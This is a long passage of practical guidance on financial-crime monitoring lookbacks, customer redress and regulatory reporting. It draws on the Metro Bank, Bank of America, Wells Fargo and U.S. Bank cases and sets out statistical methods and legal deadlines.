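κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Common rules of thumb treat 0.61 as fairly good, but the cutoffs are arbitrary. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 200 alerts, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.44 to 0.77.

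For a lookback, it may be more useful to know that when one reviewer escalated an alert, the other also escalated it only two-thirds of the time. The reviewers disagreed on 20 of the 200 alerts. At that rate, they would disagree on 60 of the 600 in the main sample, far more than the nine that needed escalation. The real number should be lower because the main sample contains fewer difficult alerts, but even a few disagreements could change the estimate considerably. The bank should discuss the 20 disagreements with both reviewers, clarify its instructions and test them again on different alerts.

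Kappa measures consistency, but two people with the same training can make the same mistake. To check accuracy, the team can mix in some alerts whose correct answer it already knows from a thorough investigation. The team can also use these alerts to test a language model that helps with the reading. The model's agreement with an analyst means little if it has seen that analyst's notes.

### Activity that never raised an alert

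Closed alerts at least come in a list. If the system never raised an alert, the team has to search through ordinary payments, and a random sample is a poor way to do this. If one payment in 1,000 is laundering, a sample of 600 payments has a 55 percent chance of containing none:

0.999^600 ≈ 0.55

It is usually better to run the missing payments through the scenarios that should have examined them and then read the resulting alerts. This finds what the system would have flagged if it had worked, but not what the scenarios were never designed to detect.

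If the threshold may be wrong, the team can sample activity just below it, as Bank of America did and U.S. Bank did for years. In November 2011, U.S. Bank staff concluded that an average of half the transactions they had reviewed below the limits over the previous year led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the limits.

A consultant later sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below U.S. Bank's limits in 2013. For 26 of them, or 38 percent, he could find no reasonable explanation for the unusual activity. If the sample was random, the 95 percent interval runs from about 27 to 51 percent. That range is too wide to predict the number of late SARs, but even 27 percent would show that the limits were too strict.

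Two different search methods can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose that a corrected set of rules finds 40 suspicious customers, a separate search by investigators finds 30, and 12 customers appear in both results. The investigators found 12 of the 40 customers that the rules found, or 30 percent. If they also found 30 percent of all suspicious customers, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

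The two searches together found 58 cases, so about 42 remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes the searches are independent, which is doubtful here because both tend to find the most obvious cases. The real total is therefore probably higher than 100.

### Metro Bank

Metro Bank, a British retail bank, had to search for suspicious activity in transactions that its monitoring system had never checked. Between June 2016 and December 2020, the bank failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion, about 6 percent of its transactions by number and 7.6 percent by value. The FCA fined it £16.7 million in November 2024.

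The bank started using automated transaction monitoring on 6 June 2016. The system received separate records for customers, accounts and transactions. It accepted a transaction only if it already held the record of the account, and an account only if it already held the record of the customer.

The main fault affected customers who opened an account and used it on the same day. Their account records carried the next day's date, but the software that collected records for monitoring looked for the previous day's date, so it left these accounts out. The monitoring system then rejected every transaction on them until someone updated the account record. The fault affected about 166,000 accounts and at least 46.7 million transactions.

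Bushnell suspects that the error was especially damaging, because criminals are surely at least as likely as other customers to use an account on the day they open it. The FCA doesn't make this point, and nobody has published figures to test it. But the possibility is a good reason not to estimate what Metro missed from the share of monitored payments that were suspicious.

The system put rejected records into folders that the bank called "Bad Data". One team corrected customer records, but by May 2018 it could repair only about a third of them, partly because it had no access to those from the bank's partnerships with financial advisers and other intermediaries. The bank had no process for rejected accounts or transactions. The folders also filled up with Metro's internal transfers, which didn't need monitoring, so nobody could see how many customers' payments were in the folders.

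Junior staff raised the problem in 2017. In January 2018 a senior committee agreed to review it and discuss the results the next month. Someone then removed this action from the final minutes because there was "no context" and nobody had yet substantiated the concern. The committee therefore had no reminder to ask for the missing evidence, and it didn't discuss the problem again until April 2019.

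Staff gathered some evidence anyway. A report completed by April 2018 found that the system was not monitoring 5,849 customers, only 0.48 percent of the total, but was rejecting 10.8 percent of transactions in March. The transaction figure was too high because it included internal transfers, but it was still a much better warning than the number of customers. Staff raised the issue with senior colleagues, but another committee stopped tracking it and passed it to a junior employee who was moving to a different team.

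Metro found the date error on 17 April 2019 while testing an upgrade to its main banking system. It told the FCA on 29 May and installed a fix on 21 July. Rejected transactions fell from about 1.35 million in July to 438 in August. It took until 17 December 2020 for the bank to start checking daily that the monitoring system had received all the records.

### How Metro searched the missing payments

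Metro began its lookback in July 2019 by comparing all the accounts in its records with those in the monitoring system on 1 July. About 238,000 were missing. The date error explained 166,358 of them, and nearly all the others had never had a transaction.

The bank also included accounts it had monitored properly if they belonged to the same customers. Some scenarios depend on a customer's behaviour across several accounts, so they wouldn't have worked correctly on the missing accounts alone.

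Metro's monitoring system rejected any transaction whose date had passed, so Metro copied the system's scenarios and ran the old payments through them separately. This produced 10,162 alerts, which staff reviewed between April and October 2020.

An internal audit of the lookback then found another coding error. Metro had linked the missing accounts to 152,225 customers, but the correct number was 212,205. Correcting the error produced 4,946 more alerts, which staff reviewed between January and March 2022.

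| Metro Bank's lookback | First review, 2020 | After the audit, 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,162 | 4,946 | 15,108 |
| SARs | 124 | 29 | 153 |
| Notices closing customers' accounts | 36 | 7 | 43 |

The audit was worthwhile, since about a fifth of the SARs came from alerts that the first review had left out, but it came late. A second person could have compared the number of customers with the bank's records before anyone read an alert, and would have found almost 60,000 missing.

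Before the lookback began, Metro had already filed 1,403 SARs on customers who were later included in it, so the 153 were additional reports. The FCA doesn't say whether the earlier SARs concerned the unmonitored payments.

The lookback included 46.7 million unmonitored transactions. Metro couldn't determine exactly why its system had rejected another 13.8 million, and the FCA describes no later review of them. These averaged about £1,430 each, compared with £680 for those in the lookback, so the two groups may not have contained the same share of suspicious payments.

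The choice of 1 July may have contributed to this gap. A list of accounts missing on that date would omit any account that had been missing in 2017 but had since entered the system, even though its early payments had gone unmonitored. This is an inference from the FCA's description of the method. Metro could have avoided the risk by listing rejected transactions from the whole period instead of accounts missing on one date.

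The FCA doesn't describe Metro's monitoring as machine learning, but a wrong customer list would distort a lookback on a learned model just as badly. Such a model would probably also be harder to rebuild outside its original system than a set of rules would be to copy.

### Reading everything or reading a sample

A sample can show how serious a failure is, but it can't identify most of the customers involved. After reading 600 alerts, the invented bank could investigate nine of them further. It knew there were probably many others but not which ones. If a group contains a substantial share of missed cases, someone has to read all of it.

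Reading everything takes people away from current work. The invented bank now receives 10,000 alerts a month, and its analysts can handle about 7,000. Reading the remaining 5,700 alerts in the higher group would take about four-fifths of a month's capacity. If the analysts did this without extra help, the backlog would grow by about 8,700 that month instead of 3,000. They would find 161 more alerts that needed escalation, about one in 35 of those they read.

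Reading the rest of the lower group would take just as long and find at most about 60 alerts that needed escalation, or one in 95, and perhaps none. The bank would do better to spend that time on new alerts, where the suspicious money may still be in the account. It could also read another 300 from the lower group. If none needed escalation, the upper limit would fall from about 60 to 30. To lower it to six, the bank would have to read well over 2,000 without finding one.

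Other firms' results are a poor substitute for a sample.

| Lookback | Transactions examined | Alerts | SARs | SARs per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro Bank | 112.7 million | 15,108 | 153 | 1.0 |
| Coinbase Europe | 30.4 million | 255,125 | 2,708 | 1.1 |
| U.S. Bank | About 1.7 billion | More than 24,000 | 2,121 | Just under 9 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because one SAR can cover several alerts. But Metro's rate would have predicted about 240 SARs for U.S. Bank instead of the actual 2,121.

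### Delay

Missed cases become less useful over time because the money moves on and the police have less chance of stopping it. But a hurried lookback can overlook whole groups of customers, as Metro's first review did.

Coinbase Europe's lookback suggests that thoroughness doesn't always cause the delay. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), Coinbase Inc., the American sister company that ran the monitoring, finished rerunning the faulty rules in August 2022. This left 184,790 transactions to review, but nobody started on them until at least May 2023, about nine months later.

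The company then reviewed the riskiest transactions first. It had finished about 93 percent by the end of March 2024, but the rest took until March 2025. Some reports reached the authorities more than three years after the transaction. Starting promptly would have saved about nine months without leaving out any cases.

A firm can reduce the conflict between speed and completeness by working in stages. It reads the riskiest group first and passes on each suspicious case as soon as that case is ready, while other people check the list of records and sample the remaining groups. The invented bank should pass on the nine cases it found in its sample without waiting until it has found all 170.

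Reviewing the riskiest cases first distorts early estimates. If the first thousand alerts contain 50 that needed escalation, the next thousand will probably contain fewer. Any estimate for the whole population should therefore come from the separate random sample.

### When to widen the search

The team should decide in advance what would make it look further, because a firm often has reasons to stop. For example, the OCC treated the late SARs from U.S. Bank's lookback as additional violations. The OCC (2024) also reserved the right to fine TD Bank again over the results of its lookback, although it required the bank to hire an independent third party to do the search.

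Law360 suggests that a successful lookback may have the narrowest possible scope. This makes sense if a sample supports the limits, but it is risky if the firm chooses a narrow scope because it expects to find problems outside it.

For the invented bank, the following results would justify a wider search:

- **A missed case in the lower group.** Even one in the sample of 300 would raise the upper limit from about 60 alerts to about 95. The team should find out why the corrected model still gave it a low score and read other alerts that share the cause.
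- **Missed cases in January or February.** These would mean that the blank field wasn't the only problem, so the team should move the start date back and sample earlier months until it finds when the problem began.
- **A total that doesn't match.** If the alert file and the model's log contain different numbers of closures, the team should explain the difference before it relies on any estimate.
- **The same fault elsewhere.** If sanctions screening also uses the blank country field, it needs its own lookback.

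The team can start with a new random sample from the wider area and review everything there only if the results justify it. The chair should decide whether to continue and record the reasons with equal care either way.

### Customers whom the system wrongly flagged

To count harmful alerts, the team should start with every account that the firm froze, restricted or closed during the period, and then trace which of these actions followed a faulty alert. Starting with the alerts could miss restrictions that staff entered by hand.

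The team has to ask whether the corrected system would still have raised the alert, and whether the facts justified the restriction. A customer may deserve investigation for a reason that wasn't in the faulty alert. Someone other than the analyst who approved the restriction should answer both questions, and should read the file without seeing that analyst's decision.

Sampling is useful for false alerts that only wasted an analyst's time, but account restrictions need a full review, because someone has to find and release every wrongly frozen account. A full review is also more practical for restrictions, since there are usually far fewer of them than alerts.

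A lookback also produces false alerts. Metro's produced 15,108 alerts and only 153 SARs, so most of the customers it flagged had probably done nothing wrong. A firm that restricted accounts as soon as an old payment raised an alert would harm a new group of customers while trying to correct its earlier mistakes.

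## Putting right the harm to customers

The fault at the invented bank didn't freeze any accounts, but two real banks, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, locked many innocent customers out of their money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued orders against both in 2022, and they settled without admitting or denying its findings. Both cases concern fraud checks rather than money-laundering checks, and the CFPB doesn't describe either system as machine learning.

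### Bank of America's fraud filter

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states on prepaid debit cards. Thieves were stealing from the cards, and some criminals who had obtained benefits were falsely reporting thefts to get more money. When a cardholder reported a payment she hadn't made, US law required the bank to investigate. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), staff might compare the location of the payment with her home, check cash machine footage or contact her.

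On 28 September 2020, after a surge in claims, the bank introduced an automated filter that checked each claim against three indicators, which the order doesn't name. If a claim matched any one of them, the bank refused it without an investigation and froze the card account. Customers couldn't withdraw money from a frozen account or receive new benefits in it, so theft victims whose claims were refused this way lost the stolen money and couldn't use what was left.

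In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". By June 2021 the bank had wrongly refused about 188,000 claims. It had also run the filter on more than 11,000 older claims that it had already investigated and paid, and taken back the money. Until at least December 2021, it corrected those reversals only for cardholders who asked.

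Cardholders struggled to get their accounts unfrozen. The bank generally sent Californians to the state's benefits agency to prove their identity, although in August 2020 the agency was resolving only 1 percent of its incoming calls. For months the bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. Some cardholders went months without benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

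The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. The CFPB also banned the bank from refusing a benefit-card claim or freezing a card account solely because of an automated fraud filter. The order binds only this bank and these cards, but the same reasoning should apply to a machine-learning model's score or an AI agent's recommendation, because the ban addresses the bank's failure to investigate.

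The OCC ended its order against Bank of America in June 2026, as Hill (2026) reports in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*. The CFPB's order runs until at least July 2027 under its own terms, but the CFPB does end some orders early. According to Banking Dive, one such order was against U.S. Bank, which had frozen unemployment benefits in 2020 until customers verified their identities. The CFPB (2025) ended that order after the bank had made the redress payments. The CFPB's archived announcement of the Bank of America case has no notice of an early end, which is weak evidence that the order still stands.

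### Wells Fargo's account freezes

From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo used an automated system to find accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit. When the bank believed that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts. More than a million people couldn't access any of the money in their accounts for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money.

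In its announcement, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter", but according to its order against Wells Fargo, the system picked out accounts for employees to review. Human review evidently didn't prevent the harm. Even if an employee was right about a bad cheque, the bank would freeze the customer's wages along with it.

The order therefore required Wells Fargo to use a narrower restriction, such as a hold on the suspect deposit, whenever this was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. If a customer had $2,500 in wages in her account and deposited a suspect cheque for $500, a hold on the cheque would leave her wages available. The bank could still block a whole account when the risk justified it.

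The order has ended, as Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Terminates 2022 Consent Order Against Wells Fargo* reports that the CFPB's page confirms this.

### Finding people and restoring access

A firm that waits for complaints will miss customers who gave up, moved away or never learned why their card stopped working. Bank of America's refusal letters to Californians didn't mention the freeze, and some cardholders never received any notice of it.

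The firm can start with the list of restricted accounts from the lookback. It should add joint holders, former customers and any other accounts it froze along with the flagged one. The CFPB required Bank of America to include people who no longer had an active card. If a letter came back or someone didn't cash a cheque, the bank had to keep trying for 360 days to find a current address.

Restoring access is more urgent than calculating compensation. If the firm can't decide a case at once, it can reduce the freeze to a hold on the disputed amount or allow payments for rent and food, unless a court order or sanctions law forbids this.

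In March 2021 Bank of America began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, and cardholders could remove a block by proving their identity. Proof of identity helps when the bank suspects that a stranger is using the account, but it doesn't resolve a suspicion of money laundering, because a launderer can also prove who he is. In laundering cases the firm needs evidence about the money, such as an invoice or a contract for the sale of a house.

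### Deciding each case again

A reviewer who had no part in the original decision should decide each case again without seeing the model's score, its explanation or the first analyst's conclusion. A reviewer who saw a score of 0.95 might look for reasons to justify it.

She has to answer two questions, because a restriction that was reasonable in March may have become unreasonable by May. The table shows a proposed response to each combination of answers.

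| | Justified now | Not justified now |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified at the time** | Keep the restriction and set a date to review it | Lift it, and compensate for any avoidable delay in lifting it |
| **Not justified at the time** | Keep it, but record the original mistake | Lift it and compensate for the whole period |

When the reviewer judges whether the original restriction was justified, her file should end just before it began. Later entries, such as a missed rent payment, would reveal that the bank had frozen the account. She can then read whatever the customer has sent since and decide whether a restriction is justified today. The bank can also mix in similar accounts that it never restricted, so she can't assume every file ended in a freeze.

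A reviewer who can't see the model's score may miss a real pattern that the model found across thousands of accounts, because nobody could see it in one customer's file. After she has recorded her decision, a colleague can therefore compare it with the corrected model's score. If the score is still high, someone should examine the payments behind it before the firm releases the money.

This work takes time, which was Bank of America's reason for avoiding it. If each review took half an hour, reviewing the 188,000 wrongly refused claims would take 94,000 hours, or about 55 people working for a year. Staff would also have had to read the claims that the filter refused correctly. But if a short check finds no ground for a freeze other than a faulty alert, a firm can lift the freeze without a full review. It can reserve detailed reviews for restrictions that it wants to keep.

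### Risk ratings and shared fraud markers

A wrongly flagged customer may still have a higher risk rating after the firm unfreezes her account. If the monitoring model uses that rating, her next ordinary payment is more likely to raise an alert. An analyst who sees two alerts may be less inclined to dismiss the second. The firm should correct the rating, the notes on her file and any internal watchlist. It should keep the old entries where only reviewers can see them, because they are evidence of what went wrong.

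The hypothetical bank needs to do this for 5,830 of the 6,000 alerts it reopened, because those alerts turned out not to need escalation. Otherwise, its search for missed cases could make thousands of harmless alerts look like a history of suspicion.

Shared fraud markers can do more damage because other firms rely on them. In the UK, members of the fraud-prevention body Cifas can record a marker that stays on file for up to six years and may lead other banks to refuse the person an account. US banks share account histories through consumer reporting agencies such as ChexSystems. Correcting the bank's own records doesn't correct these shared records.

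The law requires some of this work. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under US law, a firm that regularly supplies information to a consumer reporting agency must promptly send a correction when it finds that the information was wrong. The firm should then check the shared database, because the correction may not have changed the record.

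### Compensation

The CFPB required Bank of America to repay customers the value of the payments in the claims it had wrongly refused, and to add a lump sum for the financial harm they suffered while they couldn't use their accounts. The bank also had to let customers with larger losses ask for more by submitting evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* estimated the total redress at hundreds of millions of dollars.

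The order against Wells Fargo required the bank to pay at least $150 to each affected customer or group of joint account holders. The bank was providing over $160 million to more than a million customers, an average of about $160. Both totals are rounded, but most people probably received little more than the minimum.

A flat payment is quick and requires no paperwork, which a customer may have lost if she was evicted. But $150 is far less than an eviction costs her. A firm can pay every affected customer a set amount based on how long she had no access to her account, and consider larger losses individually. Someone outside the firm should judge those larger claims, since the firm would otherwise decide how much it owes.

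Neither bank could make customers give up legal rights in exchange for payment. But Bank of America didn't have to pay people whom the state had disqualified from benefits, or whose accounts the bank had frozen while investigating suspected financial crime with law enforcement. These exclusions are reasonable if they rest on separate evidence. If a firm excluded people because the faulty filter had flagged them, it would be using the original mistake to justify refusing redress.

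### Whether some groups were flagged more often

A fault may affect some groups much more than others. The firm can compare groups by nationality, sex, age or another characteristic, if the law lets it use the data. Four measures are useful, and all of them count customers rather than alerts:

- **False-flag rate:** innocent customers whom the system flagged, divided by all innocent customers.
- **Miss rate:** guilty customers whom the system didn't flag, divided by all guilty customers.
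- **False share:** innocent customers whom the system flagged, divided by all flagged customers.
- **Wrongful restriction rate:** innocent customers whom the firm restricted, divided by all innocent customers.

These measures can conflict when the true crime rate (the base rate) differs between groups. In this invented comparison, the system treats innocent people in both groups the same way.

| Invented comparison | Group A | Group B |
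|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Guilty customers | 100 | 20 |
| Guilty and flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Innocent and flagged | 198 | 200 |
| False-flag rate | 2% | 2% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False share | 71% | 93% |

Group B could complain that 93 percent of its flagged customers are innocent, compared with 71 percent in Group A. But the bank can't equalise the false share without changing another measure. If p is the share of customers who are guilty, r the share of guilty customers flagged, and s the false share, the false-flag rate is

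f = r × p/(1 − p) × s/(1 − s)

To reduce the share of Group B's flagged customers who are innocent to 71 percent, while still catching 80 percent of the group's guilty customers, the system would have to flag only 0.4 percent of its innocent customers. An innocent customer in Group A would then be five times as likely to be flagged as an innocent customer in Group B.

For redress, the false-flag and wrongful restriction rates matter most because they measure the risk to innocent people. They are also easier to estimate. Nearly all customers are innocent, so the bank can divide by the total number of customers rather than the number of innocent ones and get almost the same answer. For Group A, this gives 1.98 percent instead of 2 percent.

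The miss rate is much harder to compare, because nobody knows how many guilty customers each group contains, and past reports are a poor guide. Suppose both groups contained 100 guilty customers, but the bank investigated half of Group A and a quarter of Group B at random. It would find about 50 in Group A and 25 in Group B, so Group A would look twice as criminal only because the bank had investigated a larger share of it. A random sample from each group avoids this problem, but it has to be very large to contain enough guilty customers.

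A difference may also be due to chance. Suppose a bank wrongly froze 60 of 20,000 customers in one group and 80 of 80,000 in another. The rates are 0.3 and 0.1 percent, a ratio of 3. If the cases are independent, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is

3 × e^(±1.96√(1/60 + 1/80)) ≈ 2.1 to 4.2

so chance is an unlikely explanation. A cause other than group membership is still possible, such as heavier use of cash. Comparing customers with similar payments can test this, but it can also hide the problem. If a rule flags transfers to one country, and nearly everyone who sends money there comes from the same ethnic group, comparing only people who send money there will show no difference.

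Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, a neutral rule that particularly disadvantages people of one ethnic origin is discriminatory unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing money laundering is a legitimate aim, but the bank would still have to show that its rule helps prevent it and that a narrower rule would not be enough.

### What a firm may tell the customer

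A firm can tell a wrongly restricted customer when the restriction began and ended, that a fault caused it, and how to claim compensation. It generally can't tell her whether anyone filed a suspicious activity report (SAR).

The limits vary by country. The US ban doesn't cover the underlying payments. From 10 July 2027, Article 73 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, will go further by forbidding a firm to disclose that it is assessing or has assessed a customer's transactions for a possible report. A letter explaining that a money-laundering alert caused the freeze might break that rule, while one that mentions a fault in the bank's systems probably wouldn't.

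Staff should give every customer who asks about reports the same answer, such as "We never comment on whether we have made a report about any customer". If staff told customers without a report that none existed, other customers could infer from a refusal to answer that they had been reported.

A bank can keep its reasons for freezing an account secret without giving the customer a false explanation. Bank of America's call-centre agents told some Californians that the state had frozen their accounts, when the bank had done it. This sent people to the wrong place for help.

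### When a report now looks mistaken

A SAR is mistaken if its facts are wrong. At the invented bank, for example, an analyst might have described a foreign transfer as domestic because the country field was blank. A customer's innocence doesn't by itself make a SAR mistaken, because a SAR records a suspicion.

In the US, FinCEN's filing instructions require a firm to file a corrected report when it finds errors in the data it reported. The firm should explain what was wrong and why, and keep both versions. It can't erase the financial intelligence unit's copy or tell the customer about the correction. If the reported facts were right but a later document explains them, the firm should ask the unit how to submit this information, since procedures differ between countries.

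Correcting the report doesn't undo its effects inside the firm. Staff with access to SARs also need to check whether the mistaken report raised the customer's risk rating or contributed to a decision to close her account.

### Could redress tip off criminals?

Telling a customer that the bank made a mistake doesn't reveal a report, though some compliance staff may object that letters and payments would warn criminals that the bank had noticed them. A customer with a frozen account already knows that something is wrong, and if the review has cleared him, there may be no investigation to protect.

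The pattern of payments is a greater danger. Suppose a bank announces redress for 1,000 customers whose accounts were frozen, then pays everyone except the 50 under investigation. An unpaid customer who knows how the bank chose can infer that he is one of the 50. If the bank also delays payment to 200 other customers for ordinary reasons, such as an unconfirmed address, only 50 of the 250 unpaid customers, or 20 percent, are under investigation. That is still four times the 5 percent share among all 1,000 customers.

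Delaying innocent people just to hide which customers are suspects would be wrong. The bank could instead pay the fixed sum to all 1,000 customers, without necessarily releasing the disputed money. At $150 each, paying the 50 suspects would cost $7,500. If the bank can't pay someone, it can avoid publishing the exact criteria and use the same neutral wording for every delay. Before the bank sends letters, a staff member with access to SARs should check the list for active inquiries and, if necessary, ask the investigators about timing.

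The objection therefore supports care in individual cases but doesn't justify withholding redress from everyone. The CFPB required payments in both of its 2022 cases and excluded suspected criminals in the Bank of America case. Some criminals may still have learned something, but the regulator evidently considered redress workable despite that risk.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing someone's only bank account would normally count as such an effect. The article still applies if an employee signs off on the decision but merely confirms what the software recommends. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision under the article if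 another firm draws strongly on it.

Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If the bank relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards, so a customer whose account is frozen under anti-money-laundering law may not have the same rights. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so firms should check the version in force.

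From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will allow automated decisions, including those made with AI, but require meaningful human intervention when a firm decides whether to accept or keep a customer, carry out a one-off transaction, or change the level of checks on a customer. The customer will be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a SAR. These decisions don't clearly include a temporary freeze on an existing account, although the Dutch Banking Association interprets the requirement as covering blocked transactions.

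Wells Fargo's case shows why the reviewer needs authority to change the account restriction as well as to decide whether the alert was right. If the reviewer can confirm or reject a suspicion but can't choose a smaller hold, a customer may get a human decision and still lose access to all their money.

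## Reporting to regulators and financial intelligence units

A bank that discovers a surveillance failure may have to report suspicious customers to the financial intelligence unit, tell its supervisor that a control failed, and file a separate report about the computer fault. Each duty has its own deadline, and fulfilling one seldom satisfies another. For example, a bank could send 170 suspicious activity reports (SARs) without telling its supervisor that a model was wrongly closing alerts.

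Most of these duties apply whatever kind of software failed, whether a fixed rule, a learned score or an AI agent. The exception is the EU's AI Act, which imposes its own reporting duty for some AI systems.

### Duties and deadlines

In the table, PRA stands for the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks. SUP is the supervision manual in the FCA's rulebook, and CFR is the US Code of Federal Regulations.

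| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: SAR | Knowledge or suspicion of money laundering, or reasonable grounds for it | National Crime Agency | As soon as practicable | The person, the property and the grounds | Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, sections 330–331 |
| EU: SAR | Knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds to suspect criminal proceeds or terrorist financing | National financial intelligence unit | Promptly | Facts and grounds, in a national format | Directive (EU) 2015/849, Article 33; from 10 July 2027, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, Article 69 |
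| US: SAR from a bank | Facts that may justify a report | FinCEN | 30 days, or up to 60 without a suspect | FinCEN's form and a narrative | 31 CFR 1020.320 |
| UK and EU: STOR | Reasonable suspicion of market abuse | Market regulator | Without delay | The trades, the people and the reasons | Market Abuse Regulation, Article 16 |
| UK: failed control | A significant failure or rule breach | FCA, and the PRA for banks | Immediately for a breach, even a possible one | Circumstances, rule and repair | Principle 11; SUP 15.3 |
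| EU: failed control | Mostly set by national law | National supervisor | Varies | Varies | National law |
| US: failed control | No general federal duty on banks | Federal supervisor or FinCEN | None | Voluntary disclosure | None |
| UK: technology incident, from 18 March 2027 | Risk of serious harm to consumers, firms or markets | FCA, PRA or both | 24 hours after deciding it is reportable; 4 hours after detection for payment services | A short form, with later updates from larger firms | SUP 15.18 |
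| EU: technology incident | A major incident affecting critical services | National financial regulator | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Initial, intermediate and final reports | Digital Operational Resilience Act, Article 19 |
| US: technology incident at a bank | Material disruption of the bank's operations | Federal supervisor | 36 hours after deciding it is reportable | No set form | 12 CFR Part 53 for OCC banks; similar rules for others |
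| EU: AI incident | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | The incident and its link to the system | AI Act, Article 73 |

US brokers have no separate form for market abuse, so they report suspected insider dealing or manipulation in a SAR.

### Suspicious activity found late

A lookback doesn't suspend the SAR deadlines. The deadline for each customer runs from when the bank has grounds to suspect that customer, even if staff still have thousands of other alerts to read. In the US, according to LexBlog, the usual 30 days become 60 if the bank can't identify a suspect. This extension will rarely apply in a lookback on alerts, because an alert normally names a customer.

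A late SAR should state when the activity took place, when the bank found it and why the report is late. One sentence about the software fault is enough. An investigator who receives 170 reports with the same long account of a blank data field will have to search each one for the facts about the customer.

A US bank files an amended report to correct errors in an earlier report or to add what it later learns about the same activity. If the activity goes on, it files a continuing report. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, guidance that FinCEN and the bank supervisors issued in October 2025 sets out a timetable for continuing activity. If a bank detects the activity on day 0, it files by day 30, watches the account until day 120 and files again by day 150. A bank can instead report each new instance under the ordinary deadline.

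The ordinary US deadlines didn't change in 2026, but some firms received temporary relief. After someone gained unauthorised access to some of its systems, FinCEN extended the deadline for certain filings due between 18 November and 29 December to 30 December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026). The financial institutions covered are those that were using a particular bulk transmission method on 18 November. They still have to monitor transactions as usual.

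In the US, FinCEN has also postponed SAR duties for investment advisers from 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2028. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting firms concentrate their anti-money-laundering programmes on higher-risk activity, but according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026), the proposal doesn't cover SAR reporting. A bank therefore can't rely on it to excuse a late report.

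### Suspicious trades found late

A firm must submit a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) "without delay" once it has a reasonable suspicion, though the law doesn't set a deadline in days. A surveillance team may take time to check a client's trading history, but it shouldn't hold a finished STOR until the rest of the lookback is complete.

The 2016 EU regulation on market surveillance requires firms to be able to report old trades when later events or information make them suspicious, and to explain the delay between the trade and the STOR. If they learn something relevant after filing, they must send that too. For a firm like Dinosaur Merchant Bank, which reran its missing trades through a new system, the explanation would include when each trade should have reached surveillance and when it did.

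### Telling the supervisor that a control failed

UK firms have the broadest duty. The FCA's Principle 11 requires a firm to tell the regulator anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, and the FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements* lists "any significant failure in the firm's systems or controls" as an example. A firm must also report a significant breach of an FCA rule immediately, even if it only has information which reasonably suggests that a breach may have occurred.

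The firm judges whether a breach is significant by considering possible financial losses, how often the breach happened, what it implies about the firm's controls, and any delay in finding or fixing it. A missed laundering case may cost the bank and its other customers nothing, but if a model wrongly closes alerts for two months before anyone notices, the breach would probably be significant on the last two grounds.

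Since 1 June 2026, the same chapter has given more detail about harm to customers. The FCA expects notice of circumstances that the firm thinks may affect at least 40 percent of a product's customers, or may cause two or more consumers to lose over £10,000 each. It also expects notice if redress may reach £10 million or half the product's annual revenue. For example, if a faulty filter froze two customers' accounts and each lost a £15,000 deposit on a house, the bank should tell the FCA.

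In the US, banks have no general federal duty to report a failed monitoring control, but FinCEN's 2020 statement on enforcement lists timely and voluntary disclosure among the factors the agency weighs when deciding how to respond to a violation. Brokers face a stricter rule from FINRA, the industry body that oversees them. A firm must report certain serious or widespread violations within 30 days after it concludes, or should have concluded, that it committed them.

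### The UK's new incident rules

The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) describes a single system through which UK firms will report serious technology incidents from 18 March 2027. An operational incident is an event or series of linked events that disrupts a firm's operations and either interrupts a service to someone outside the firm or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that person's data. The firm must report the incident if it reasonably believes the incident poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers, or to the soundness of firms, or to the stability or integrity of the market.

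About 90 percent of FCA-regulated firms will complete one short form. Banks and some other firms will update their report after significant changes and send a final version within 30 working days of resolving an incident, or 60 if they can't finish sooner. The law firm TLT explains that the PRA has its own thresholds for banks, but a bank will send one report to both regulators.

The 24-hour period starts when the firm decides that an incident meets a threshold. For payment services, the limit is four hours from first detection. Banks also provide payment services, so they need to know before an incident which limit applies.

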